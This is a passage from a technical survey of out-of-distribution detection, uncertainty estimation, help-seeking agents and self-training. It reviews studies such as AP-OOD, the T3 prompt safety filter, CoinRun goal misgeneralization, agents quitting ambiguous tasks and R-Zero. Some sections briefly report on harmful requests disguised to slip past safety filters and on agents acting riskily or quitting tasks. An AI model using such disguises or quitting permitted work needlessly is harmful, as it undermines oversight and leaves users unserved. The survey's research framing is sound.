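AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several query vectors w and gives a token with features z a weight proportional to exp(β zᵀw), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that match the query. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the dot product of their weighted average with w is 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens each get a weight of 0.5, and the dot product is 0. The detector compares each dot product with the same quantity for the whole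 training collection and sums the squared differences over all queries. With β = 0 and enough queries, the method reduces to the old Mahalanobis distance.

The table gives the FPR95, the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts. Deep SVDD, the best competing method on average, learns to map familiar texts close to a single point.

| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
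| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The improvement was in detecting near-OOD text (news from other publishers), where the old averages had been almost useless. Posts and dialogues were already easy to detect.

Perplexity was a poor guide on the same task. Its AUROC was 0.417 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means the model's summaries of unfamiliar articles tended to be more predictable to it than its summaries of familiar ones. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier observation that a summarizer trained on BBC news often wrote "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. This may explain the low AUROC, because a stock phrase like this is easy to predict even though it is useless as a summary.

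AP-OOD performed much worse on a model that translates English into French. Its average FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, the best competing method. On newstest2014, a collection of news sentences, it accepted 94% of the supposedly unfamiliar inputs. Translation models are usually tested on news sentences, so it is not clear that a user would want them flagged.

Perplexity was more competitive in translation, probably because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. Hofmann and colleagues argue that having many valid summaries raises aleatoric uncertainty, which obscures the signal that an input is out-of-distribution. They also tried AP-OOD on a small general-purpose language model, but they leave large ones to future work because the training data of those models is broad and undisclosed.

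### Prompts unlike acceptable ones

An operator can also choose which inputs a detector treats as familiar. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter called T3 that learns only from acceptable prompts and flags departures from them. Ordinary filters instead learn from examples of harmful text and may miss a new kind of attack.

T3 turns about 40,000 safe prompts into feature vectors, using three existing text encoders. For a new prompt, it counts how many safe prompts have the new prompt in their neighbourhood and how many fall within the new prompt's own. It also records whether each count is above zero, which gives four numbers per encoder and twelve in total. A density model fitted to the same numbers for safe prompts then scores how typical the new prompt is.

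A prompt's own neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test, so its score depends partly on the rest of the batch. T3 therefore mixes detecting a single odd input with detecting a shift across many inputs.

Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. This false alarm rate differs from the FPR95 used so far. The table compares T3 with PolyGuard, a filter trained specifically for safety.

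| Harmful text | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | PolyGuard, AUROC | PolyGuard, false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2% | 0.783 | 53% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 4% | 0.879 | 22% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17% | 0.867 | 67% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 59% | 0.860 | 65% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 88% | 0.807 | 73% |
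| XSTest (requests that resemble safe ones) | 0.580 | 88% | 0.801 | 87% |

T3's best results are for social media posts, but the safe prompts were instructions to an assistant, so T3 could have done well by telling posts from instructions, whether or not the posts were harmful. Its advantage disappeared on harmful text written as ordinary questions. Google's Perspective service, a tool for moderating comments, did better than PolyGuard on posts and comments. On the Civil Comments dataset, Perspective had a lower false alarm rate than T3 (14% against 17%).

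T3 detected one disguised attack well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests rewritten as innocent study questions. But its AUROC fell to about 0.5, as did every other method's, when it had to tell preferred responses from rejected ones in a set of human ratings. Paired responses often differed by only a word or so, and many of the preferred ones contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on having safe examples that really are safe. Even then, a filter of this kind will flag some harmless prompts because they are unusual.

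### The similarity-distance-magnitude estimator

Schmaltz's estimator combines a model's confidence with a comparison to labelled examples. Schmaltz founded Reexpress AI, which develops the method. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) introduced the original version in early 2025 and proposed using a language model with such an estimator to check other models' answers. The version described here is later and simpler.

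The language model stays fixed. A small trained layer turns its internal features into 1,000 new ones and produces a logit zᵢ for each class. The estimator then uses three quantities:

- Similarity, q, comes from going through the training examples from the nearest outwards. It counts how many in a row the model classified correctly and placed in the same class as the new input, and stops at the first exception.
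- Distance, d, is the share of held-out examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new input does. Schmaltz computes it for each class and takes the lowest value. It runs from 0 to 1, and a larger d means a closer match.
- Magnitude is the logit itself, as in softmax.

The output for class i is

(2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d·zⱼ).

Setting q = e − 2 and d = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The formula is equivalent to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, T = 1/(d · ln(2 + q)). An input with many correct neighbours close by gets a low temperature and high confidence. If an input is farther from the training examples than any held-out example was, d is 0 and all classes get the same probability. Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become nearly certain far from the data, and setting d to 0 there prevents this.

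To decide what to reject, the estimator combines the quantities again into q′, the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p, where p is the output for the predicted class. For two classes with logits 2 and 0, where softmax would always give 0.881:

| q | d | Output p | q′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 | 0.8 | 0.999 | 98 |
| 98 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 17 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.752 | 0 |

The procedure sets the cut-off for q′ by discarding the held-out examples with the lowest q′ until, in every class, the output for the correct class is at least 0.95 on about 95% of the remaining examples. For Phi-3.5 on film reviews, the cut-off was 52.2, so only the input in the top row could pass. That input's output must also exceed a threshold for its class. If no cut-off meets the 95% condition, the estimator rejects every input.

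The aim is an accuracy of at least 95% among accepted inputs, both for each predicted class and for each true class. An estimator that rejects everything meets this standard, as Schmaltz acknowledges, so the share of accepted inputs matters as much as the accuracy. On the three tests from the earlier table, the results were:

| Test | Phi-3.5, accepted | Phi-3.5, accuracy | Mixtral, accepted | Mixtral, accuracy |
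| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 68% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Social media posts | under 2% | 100% | 2% | 95% |
| Factual statements | 12% | 100% | none | – |

The estimator was trained on film reviews and rejected nearly every social media post. The posts did differ from the reviews, and Schmaltz reports that the estimator also reliably rejected texts with shuffled words. But Phi-3.5 answered correctly for about three-quarters of the posts, so the estimator rejected many that the model got right. Zhao's objection to a medical model that refuses every image from a new scanner also applies here.

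A competing method, a Bayesian last layer on Mixtral's features, accepted about 12% of the posts with 96% accuracy. It did not meet the stricter standard, because only 79% of the posts it accepted as negative were actually negative.

The perfect score on factual statements is based on about 29 statements, all of which the estimator accepted as true. A method that is 90% accurate would get 29 in a row right about 5% of the time. Mixtral had no valid cut-off for this task at the 95% target. When the target was lowered to 94%, the estimator accepted about ten statements as false, and only 80% of those were false.

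Like the nearest-neighbour score, the method has to store and search the training features, but engineers can add labelled examples later, which changes q and d without retraining. Schmaltz suggests that this could help a system that keeps learning, but has not tested it in such a system. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models* (Schmaltz, 2025) describes fine-tuning a language model so that more of its answers fall in the region that the estimator accepts.

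### Confidently and consistently wrong

The main objection to using a language model's uncertainty is that the model can give the same wrong answer every time with full confidence. If all five sampled answers had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would have been 0, just as the members of an ensemble don't disagree when they all make the same mistake. When the model is asked to check its answer, it relies on the same mistaken information.

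Mixtral had a confidence of at least 0.95 on practically all of the factual statements, yet it called 52% of the true ones false. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Their best score had an AUROC of 0.682, so it detected some of the false answers but ranked many below true ones. Training methods that reward a model for its own confidence could make confident errors more common.

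Current methods address the problem mainly with evidence from outside the model. Some train a detector on answers that people have marked as right or wrong, but such a detector can also fail after a shift. Schmaltz trained an ordinary classification layer on Phi-3.5's features to recognize false statements, then tested it on statements from a different source. The layer classified about 20 of the false statements with at least 95% confidence, but only 40% of those classifications were correct.

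The similarity count uses the same evidence more cautiously. If the model got the nearest training example wrong, q is 0 and the estimator rejects the input, however large the logits are. When tested on the factual statements with Phi-3.5, it accepted none of the false ones. The method works only where labelled examples lie close to the new input in the model's features and those features separate the cases that matter. Schmaltz proposes sending rejected inputs to a search tool, a stronger model or a person. An agent can also stop and ask for help.

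The labels can be wrong too. Schmaltz used the original estimator to find undetected labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. An isolated error can stand out when the examples around it have correct labels, but if the annotators and the model shared a misconception, the wrong labels would match the model's predictions.

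## Asking for help and learning from the answers

Once a system has flagged an unfamiliar input, it can request a label for it from a person and train on that label. Labeling takes people time, so the system has to select well which inputs to send them. It also has to learn from the new labels without losing what it learned before.

### From detection to learning

Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe such a system in a framework called SOLA (self-initiated open-world continual learning and adaptation). Their main example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When a stranger walks in, the robot first detects that the person is new. It then characterizes what it has found, because a person with luggage is probably a guest, while the staff should deal with a dog. Next it adapts, which for a guest means welcoming them and asking their name. If the guest says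 "David", the robot takes some pictures, labels them "David" and trains on them so that it can recognize him on his next visit.

The framework also includes a relevance check, so that the robot ignores new furniture. Another part is an assessment of the harm a wrong response could do. A wrong greeting may lead to a bad review for the hotel, but a wrong response by a self-driving car can kill someone, so the car slows down or stops by default when it can't characterize an object.

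Characterization may be the hardest step, because a system needs a lot of knowledge to describe something it doesn't recognize. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little work on this step.

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the framework, sets aside updates for other kinds of shift on the grounds that they are relatively easy for a system that can handle new classes. That seems wrong for concept shift. The inputs can look the same as before, so novelty detection may never trigger the learning process.

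To show that the framework is feasible, Liu and colleagues describe a working chatbot, CML (Command Matching and Learning), that turns typed commands into actions. A developer gives it a few example commands for each action, such as "switch off the light in X1", where X1 stands for a room. If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and the chatbot finds no match, it offers a short list of similar actions. The user picks the right one, and the chatbot adds "turn off the light in X1" to its examples for that action.

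CML completes the whole process without an engineer, but it avoids the hardest parts. It treats every command it fails to match as relevant, and it learns by adding a line to a list, which leaves the older lines intact. Training a neural network on new examples, by contrast, can change what it learned earlier. CML also asks for help only when matching fails, so it doesn't ask when it matches a command to the wrong action. Because it applies each new example to all users, one person's wrong answer can affect everyone.

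### Choosing what to ask

In active learning, a system chooses which examples it wants people to label. An obvious rule is to ask about the inputs with the highest total entropy, but this favours inputs that are merely noisy. Suppose an ensemble of two networks gives these probabilities of pneumonia for two X-rays:

| X-ray | Network A | Network B | Total entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
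| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly blurred | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A child's | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Total entropy selects the blurred X-ray, and mutual information selects the child's. To compare how useful a radiologist's answer would be for each X-ray, suppose both networks start out equally credible. If the radiologist finds pneumonia in the child, Bayes' rule raises the probability that network A is the better model from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the child's lungs are clear, the probability for network B rises to 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 87.5%. On average, the answer provides 0.30 bits of information about which network to believe, which equals the mutual information. For the blurred X-ray, either answer leaves both networks at 50%.

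This advantage is smaller in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two halves of the entropy formula rank images in nearly the same order, so the two rules will often pick the same inputs. Mutual information also scores each input separately, so twenty similar X-rays of the same child may all score highly, even though getting an answer for one makes asking about the other nineteen nearly pointless.

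### Adding new classes

In class-incremental learning, a model learns groups of classes, called tasks, one after another. It then has to assign an input to any of the classes it has learned, without being told which task the input belongs to. Training on a new task often changes weights that the earlier tasks relied on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues point out that good class-incremental learning also requires good OOD detection, a result Kim and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022).

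The proof starts from the fact that each class belongs to one task, so

P(class | x) = P(class | task, x) × P(task | x).

Suppose a network first learned cats and dogs, then cars and trucks. When shown a cat, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 within the animal task but gives the animal task a probability of only 0.70. The probability of "cat" among all four classes is then 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. Even if the network separated cats from dogs perfectly, that probability would rise only to 0.70.

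The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which turns the product into a sum. Here the loss is 0.408, of which 0.051 comes from telling cats from dogs and 0.357 from identifying the task. Neither part can be negative, so both must be small if the total is small.

The task probabilities can also serve as OOD detectors, one for each task. The animal detector should accept the cat, so its loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.357. The vehicle detector should reject the cat, so its loss is −ln(1 − 0.30), which is also 0.357. With more than two tasks, a detector that should reject the input can have a lower loss than the one that should accept it, but never a higher one. If a model has a low class-incremental loss, each of its detectors therefore has a loss at least as low. Conversely, a model that classifies well within each task and has good detectors also has a low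 class-incremental loss.

The theorem assumes that tasks don't overlap and that every test input belongs to one of the learned tasks. "Out-of-distribution" therefore means "from another task that the model has learned". A model could meet the condition perfectly and still classify a photograph of a mushroom as a truck if none of its tasks included mushrooms. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train such a model or prevent forgetting.

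### The moved coin

A detector is useful for seeking help only if it prompts the system to ask at the right time. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents could run to the end of the level and miss it. They had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which is called goal misgeneralization.

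In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, supplied one action per request. The researchers tested five rules for when to ask, based on the agent's output probabilities or logits, such as asking when the highest probability is low. They also tested Deep SVDD, the one-class detector from the news-summary tests.

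Every rule beat never asking for help. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat all five output rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. With the output rules, the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall, after it had passed the coin.

To find out how well asking for help could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking policies directly on the levels with moved coins. The policy that received the screen image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mainly near ledges. This suggests that the features did not represent the coin, much as the three-class network lacked features to tell dogs from cats. The evidence is indirect, because the second policy might have failed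 to use information about the coin that the features did contain.

In a follow-up experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarizes, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. In the baseline, the agent decided at random at the start of each level whether to hand over. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat this baseline for the same amount of help, but two simple rules did. Under one, the agent asked when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. Under the other, it decided at random at every step whether to ask.

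Asking for help at random steps works because levels that take longer get more help. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the chance that it has asked at least once is 18% by step 20 and 87% by step 200. An agent that reaches the coin quickly will probably finish without help, while one stuck at the wall will soon ask. Plaut notes that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, many requests would come too late.

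In a broader test, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) also found no reliable rule for when to ask for help. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, and penalized the agent for asking. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was best in several. Rules based on the agent's output probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

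These agents had to choose their thresholds before they had access to an expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation by training a weaker agent on a few of the old tasks and using the original agent as its expert. In most environments, thresholds chosen under the real test conditions were little better. But the simulation required knowing how badly the original agent would do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak agent.

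There are clearly better rules for asking for help. In 10 of the 19 environments, a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better than the best ordinary method. But a deployed agent would not have that access in advance.

### Letting language-model agents quit

An agent without a mentor can at least stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model agents on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. For example, a user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note that contained two addresses.

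Each agent did the tasks under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with the second prompt noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the third prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

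Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The third prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The table compares the first and third prompts for five of the models. Its last column gives the expected safety score if the model had behaved as it originally did but abandoned the same share of tasks at random before using any tools. A task scores 3 for safety if the agent takes no risky action.

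| Model | Safety, first → third prompt | Helpfulness, first → third prompt | Tasks quit | Safety with random quitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% | 2.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% | 0.45 |

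Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became safer, but less so than if they had quit at random, so their safety scores don't show that they recognized which tasks were dangerous. GPT-5 beat random quitting. It may have chosen well which tasks to quit, or the warnings may have made it more careful on the tasks it finished. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment had no prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

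The small loss of helpfulness is better evidence that the models chose well when to quit, since quitting at random should also sacrifice tasks that would have gone well. But the scorer seems to have given credit for quitting. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of the 144 tasks and averaged 1.03 points per task, or about 148 in total, while the 40 tasks it didn't quit could have earned at most 120. Some credit is reasonable when quitting means asking a useful question, but it makes the small loss less surprising.

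The scorer was Qwen3-32B, which also simulated the tools and was one of the models tested. All the tasks came from one benchmark. The agents were models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### When mistakes are irreversible

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the choice can't be undone. If nothing in the situation shows which is which, the agent can be perfectly calibrated, giving each action a 50% chance of being the good one, and still have no safe way to find out. Most learning algorithms with guarantees work by trying everything, which is acceptable only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. This agent can't, so it needs outside information.

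Even small risks matter when mistakes are irreversible. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The total risk over all steps therefore has to stay small, and it is not enough for the average risk per step to shrink over time.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They first proved that access to a mentor does not always prevent catastrophe. If the agent asks at a shrinking share of steps, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the agent cannot use the mentor's choice in one region to infer the right choice in another, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

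The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires the set of possible mentor policies to have a finite VC dimension and the situations not to be too concentrated in a few places. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same situation. The paper proves that an algorithm exists for which both regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a request both approach zero. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

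At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent compares the current situation with earlier ones that it asked about because they were unfamiliar and in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance to the most similar one exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor and stores the new situation with the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time to train the ordinary algorithm.

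The threshold limits the harm from a wrong action under an assumption called local generalization. If the system is in situation s and copies the mentor's action from situation s′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L‖s − s′‖, where L is a constant. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, for example, the extra risk is at most 0.02. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer.

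The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe a situation, the bounds on regret and requests over T steps grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1, halving the bound on the share of steps with a request takes 16 times as many steps. With n = 10, it takes about 4.2 million (2²²) times as many. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice.

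The algorithm does not need to know L or how to describe situations numerically, but it needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant situation. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an OOD detection score could serve as this distance, and Plaut concedes that perfect distances are unrealistic. How much inexact distances matter depends on the kind of error. If the measured distance were never wrong by more than a factor of 2, the agent would act alone only within twice the threshold, so the limit on the harm from each mistake would only double. Detection scores have no such guarantee. In the network whose features for dogs and cats overlapped, a dog could be at almost no distance from a cat. An agent relying on those features would not ask for help, and the theorem would put no useful limit on the harm.

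### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved a related result for an agent that has no mentor but has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. As Plaut describes it, the agent chooses at each step between the policy it learned in training and the fallback, which always earns 0. The trained policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation but may do enormous damage in unfamiliar ones. The agent finds out what the trained policy earns only by using it.

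The algorithm divides the possible situations into small regions. In regions close to the familiar one, it uses the trained policy until it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative. It always abstains in regions far away, even where the policy would have worked. The algorithm lets the agent explore farther out when it has more steps to learn in. The agent's regret, measured against the best possible choices, is again sublinear.

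This works only if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually with the distance between situations, so that a slightly less familiar situation can't suddenly bring disaster. The agent must also measure how unfamiliar each situation is. The agent learns where its trained policy works but does not improve that policy.

### What counts as familiar keeps changing

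Each answer also changes which inputs the system should flag. Once the hotel robot has learned to recognize David, it should stop asking about him. The algorithm from Plaut and colleagues handles this by adding each unfamiliar situation to its memory after the mentor has dealt with it. This is enough because the algorithm measures distance in a fixed space.

Training a neural network on the answers also changes the features its detector uses. Suppose a detector uses one normally distributed feature and flags inputs more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, which include 5% of familiar inputs. If an update doubles the spread of the feature, the old threshold is 0.98 standard deviations from the mean, and the detector flags 33% of familiar inputs. If the update halves the spread, the detector flags about one in 10,000 familiar inputs and may miss many unfamiliar ones.

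After each update, engineers have to run the stored examples through the new network, recompute the class means or nearest neighbours, and use held-out inputs to reset the threshold. If a monitor detects dataset shift by comparing the network's outputs on old and new data, they also have to recompute the outputs on the old data. Otherwise the monitor may flag the update as dataset shift.

The answers the system has collected are a poor basis for resetting the threshold. The system asks mostly about inputs with suspicious scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of those inputs would be too lenient. Engineers also need held-out inputs chosen at random from the familiar classes, including the new ones.

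Even a correctly refitted detector can miss what the network has forgotten. If training on David's pictures makes the hotel robot worse at recognizing John, John's old pictures are still among the familiar examples, so the detector would accept him, and the robot might call him David without asking.

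## Learning without a teacher

Without a mentor or an annotator, a system can either seek out whatever it is uncertain about or treat its most certain answers as correct and train on them. An agent that seeks uncertainty can still learn something new because it observes the outcome, as when a robot pushes an unfamiliar object and sees what happens. A model that trains on its own confident answers gets no new information about which of them are right.

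### Curiosity and the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring a high reward. A curiosity reward is one the agent computes for itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces the classic version to a 1991 proposal by Schmidhuber. In that version, a network called a world model predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. The post compares this to a cat that knocks a mug off a table once, then moves on to a new box because it has nothing left to learn from the mug.

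In random network distillation (RND), a fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network's error is usually small for observations like those it has trained on and larger for new ones. In 2018, an RND agent exceeded average human performance on the video game Montezuma's Revenge for the first time, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards*. The agent had no human demonstrations to copy.

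Prediction error is a poor guide for exploration when part of the world is random. Suppose one room has a television showing static, where the brightness of each frame is a random number with variance 1. Even the best prediction, the average brightness, will always have a mean squared error of 1. In another room, where the agent can learn what happens, the error starts at 4 and halves with every visit. After three visits it is 0.5, so an agent rewarded for prediction error now gets twice as much reward from the television and has no reason to leave it.

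Garcia, in *Hugging Face Model Foundry*, tested this in *Curiosity Cabinet*, a small simulation with a simple room, a learnable room and a room with a noisy television. An agent that always chose the room with the largest recent prediction error spent 90% of its time at the television. A second agent chose the room where the error had recently fallen most, and spent 32% of its time at the television. This stopped the fixation but did little more, since the agent divided its time almost equally among the three rooms, as it would have by choosing at random. Its final error in the learnable room was only 8% lower than the first agent's.

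A reward for epistemic uncertainty should also solve the problem, because the uncertainty in television static is purely aleatoric. Suppose each member of an ensemble estimates the average brightness from its own sample of n frames. The variance between their estimates is about 1/n, or 0.01 after 100 frames. An agent rewarded for this disagreement therefore soon gets little reward for watching the television.

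Disagreement has limits as a signal, though. A television with a thousand channels, each with its own average brightness, would keep the agent watching about a thousand times as long. A channel that reads out a telephone directory would keep the agent watching until it had memorised the directory, because that uncertainty is reducible even though the knowledge is useless. As in image classifiers, disagreement also misses mistakes that all the ensemble members share, and in practice it is hard to separate from noise.

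*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 rewards that need no task. Each agent explored freely while its world model learned from the experience. The researchers then trained the agent on a task inside the world model and measured its performance before it had practised the task in the real environment. Curiosity rewards did best overall, ahead of rewards for visiting rare states and for producing distinguishable outcomes.

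On 25 simulated movement tasks, ensemble disagreement was among the best rewards, and many of the 24 rewards did as well as agents trained directly on the task. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, plain prediction error did especially well, but the best method reached only 51% of the directly trained agent's score. Neither environment was designed to include a noisy television, so these results don't show that prediction error has overcome that problem. People still supplied the task rewards, while curiosity determined only what experience the agents collected.

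A developer can also use an agent's exploration to repair a world model. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026) describes a system from the company Odyssey in which an agent explores video games to improve a model that generates them.

### Questions that divide the solver

A language model can produce its own practice questions, and several systems use its uncertainty to choose them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward for a question is

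r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most frequent one. If five answers match, the reward is 1. If nine match it is 0.2, and if all ten match it is 0. A penalty discourages the Challenger from writing the same question over and over.

The Solver can learn the most from a question when half its answers are right, because its training compares the rewards of different answers to the same question. If every answer earns the same reward, the Solver learns nothing from the comparison. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that are right. This variance is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are.

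The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those whose most common answer gets three to seven votes. That answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the Solver trains to reproduce it. The cycle then repeats. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. The middle column shows scores for a Solver trained on questions from a Challenger that had no training of its own.

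| Model | Before | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Every model improved, but the uncertainty reward accounts for only part of the gain. For Qwen3-8B-Base, 3.5 of the 5.1 points came from practising on questions from an untrained Challenger. For the other three models, training the Challenger contributed at least about two-thirds of the gain. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, by 4.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

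The gains did not continue. Huang and colleagues followed three sizes of Qwen3 for a fourth round, with 15 training steps per round:

| Model | Before | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Larger models peaked later, and all three still ended well above their starting scores. But nothing inside the system shows when to stop. The researchers could see the peak only because the benchmarks came with correct answers.

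R-Zero uses uncertainty in both ways, and the two conflict. The Challenger looks for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, but a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. Some pseudo-labels rest on three answers out of ten. Still, removing all limits on the vote lowered the general reasoning score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above its 26.3 before training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the limits remove many ambiguous or badly posed questions.

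They cannot remove all of them. A question about loan interest that doesn't say whether the interest compounds might split the answers evenly between two readings. It would earn the full reward even though neither answer is more correct, which makes it the language model's equivalent of the noisy television. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related objection while adapting R-Zero to a model that learns to use tools. It argues that the reward measures how confused the solver is, which is an unreliable guide to whether a problem would help the solver use tools better.

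R-Zero also depends on short answers that a program can compare. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* notes that there is no simple way to check whether open-ended reasoning is correct. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to extend the approach to open-ended questions by training a judge alongside the Challenger and Solver. J-Zero still relies on predefined preference pairs, so some information about what makes a good response comes from outside the system.

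### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

Self-training with pseudo-labels is much older than language models that write their own questions. An engineer trains a classifier on labelled examples and runs it on unlabelled ones. Predictions with confidence above a threshold such as 0.95 become pseudo-labels. The engineer then trains the classifier on the original labels and the pseudo-labels together, and can repeat the process.

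Training a system on its own labels can help if the classes form separate clusters. An input near the centre of a cluster gets a confident, correct label. Training on that input pushes the boundary between classes away from the cluster, which can correct doubtful answers at the cluster's edge.

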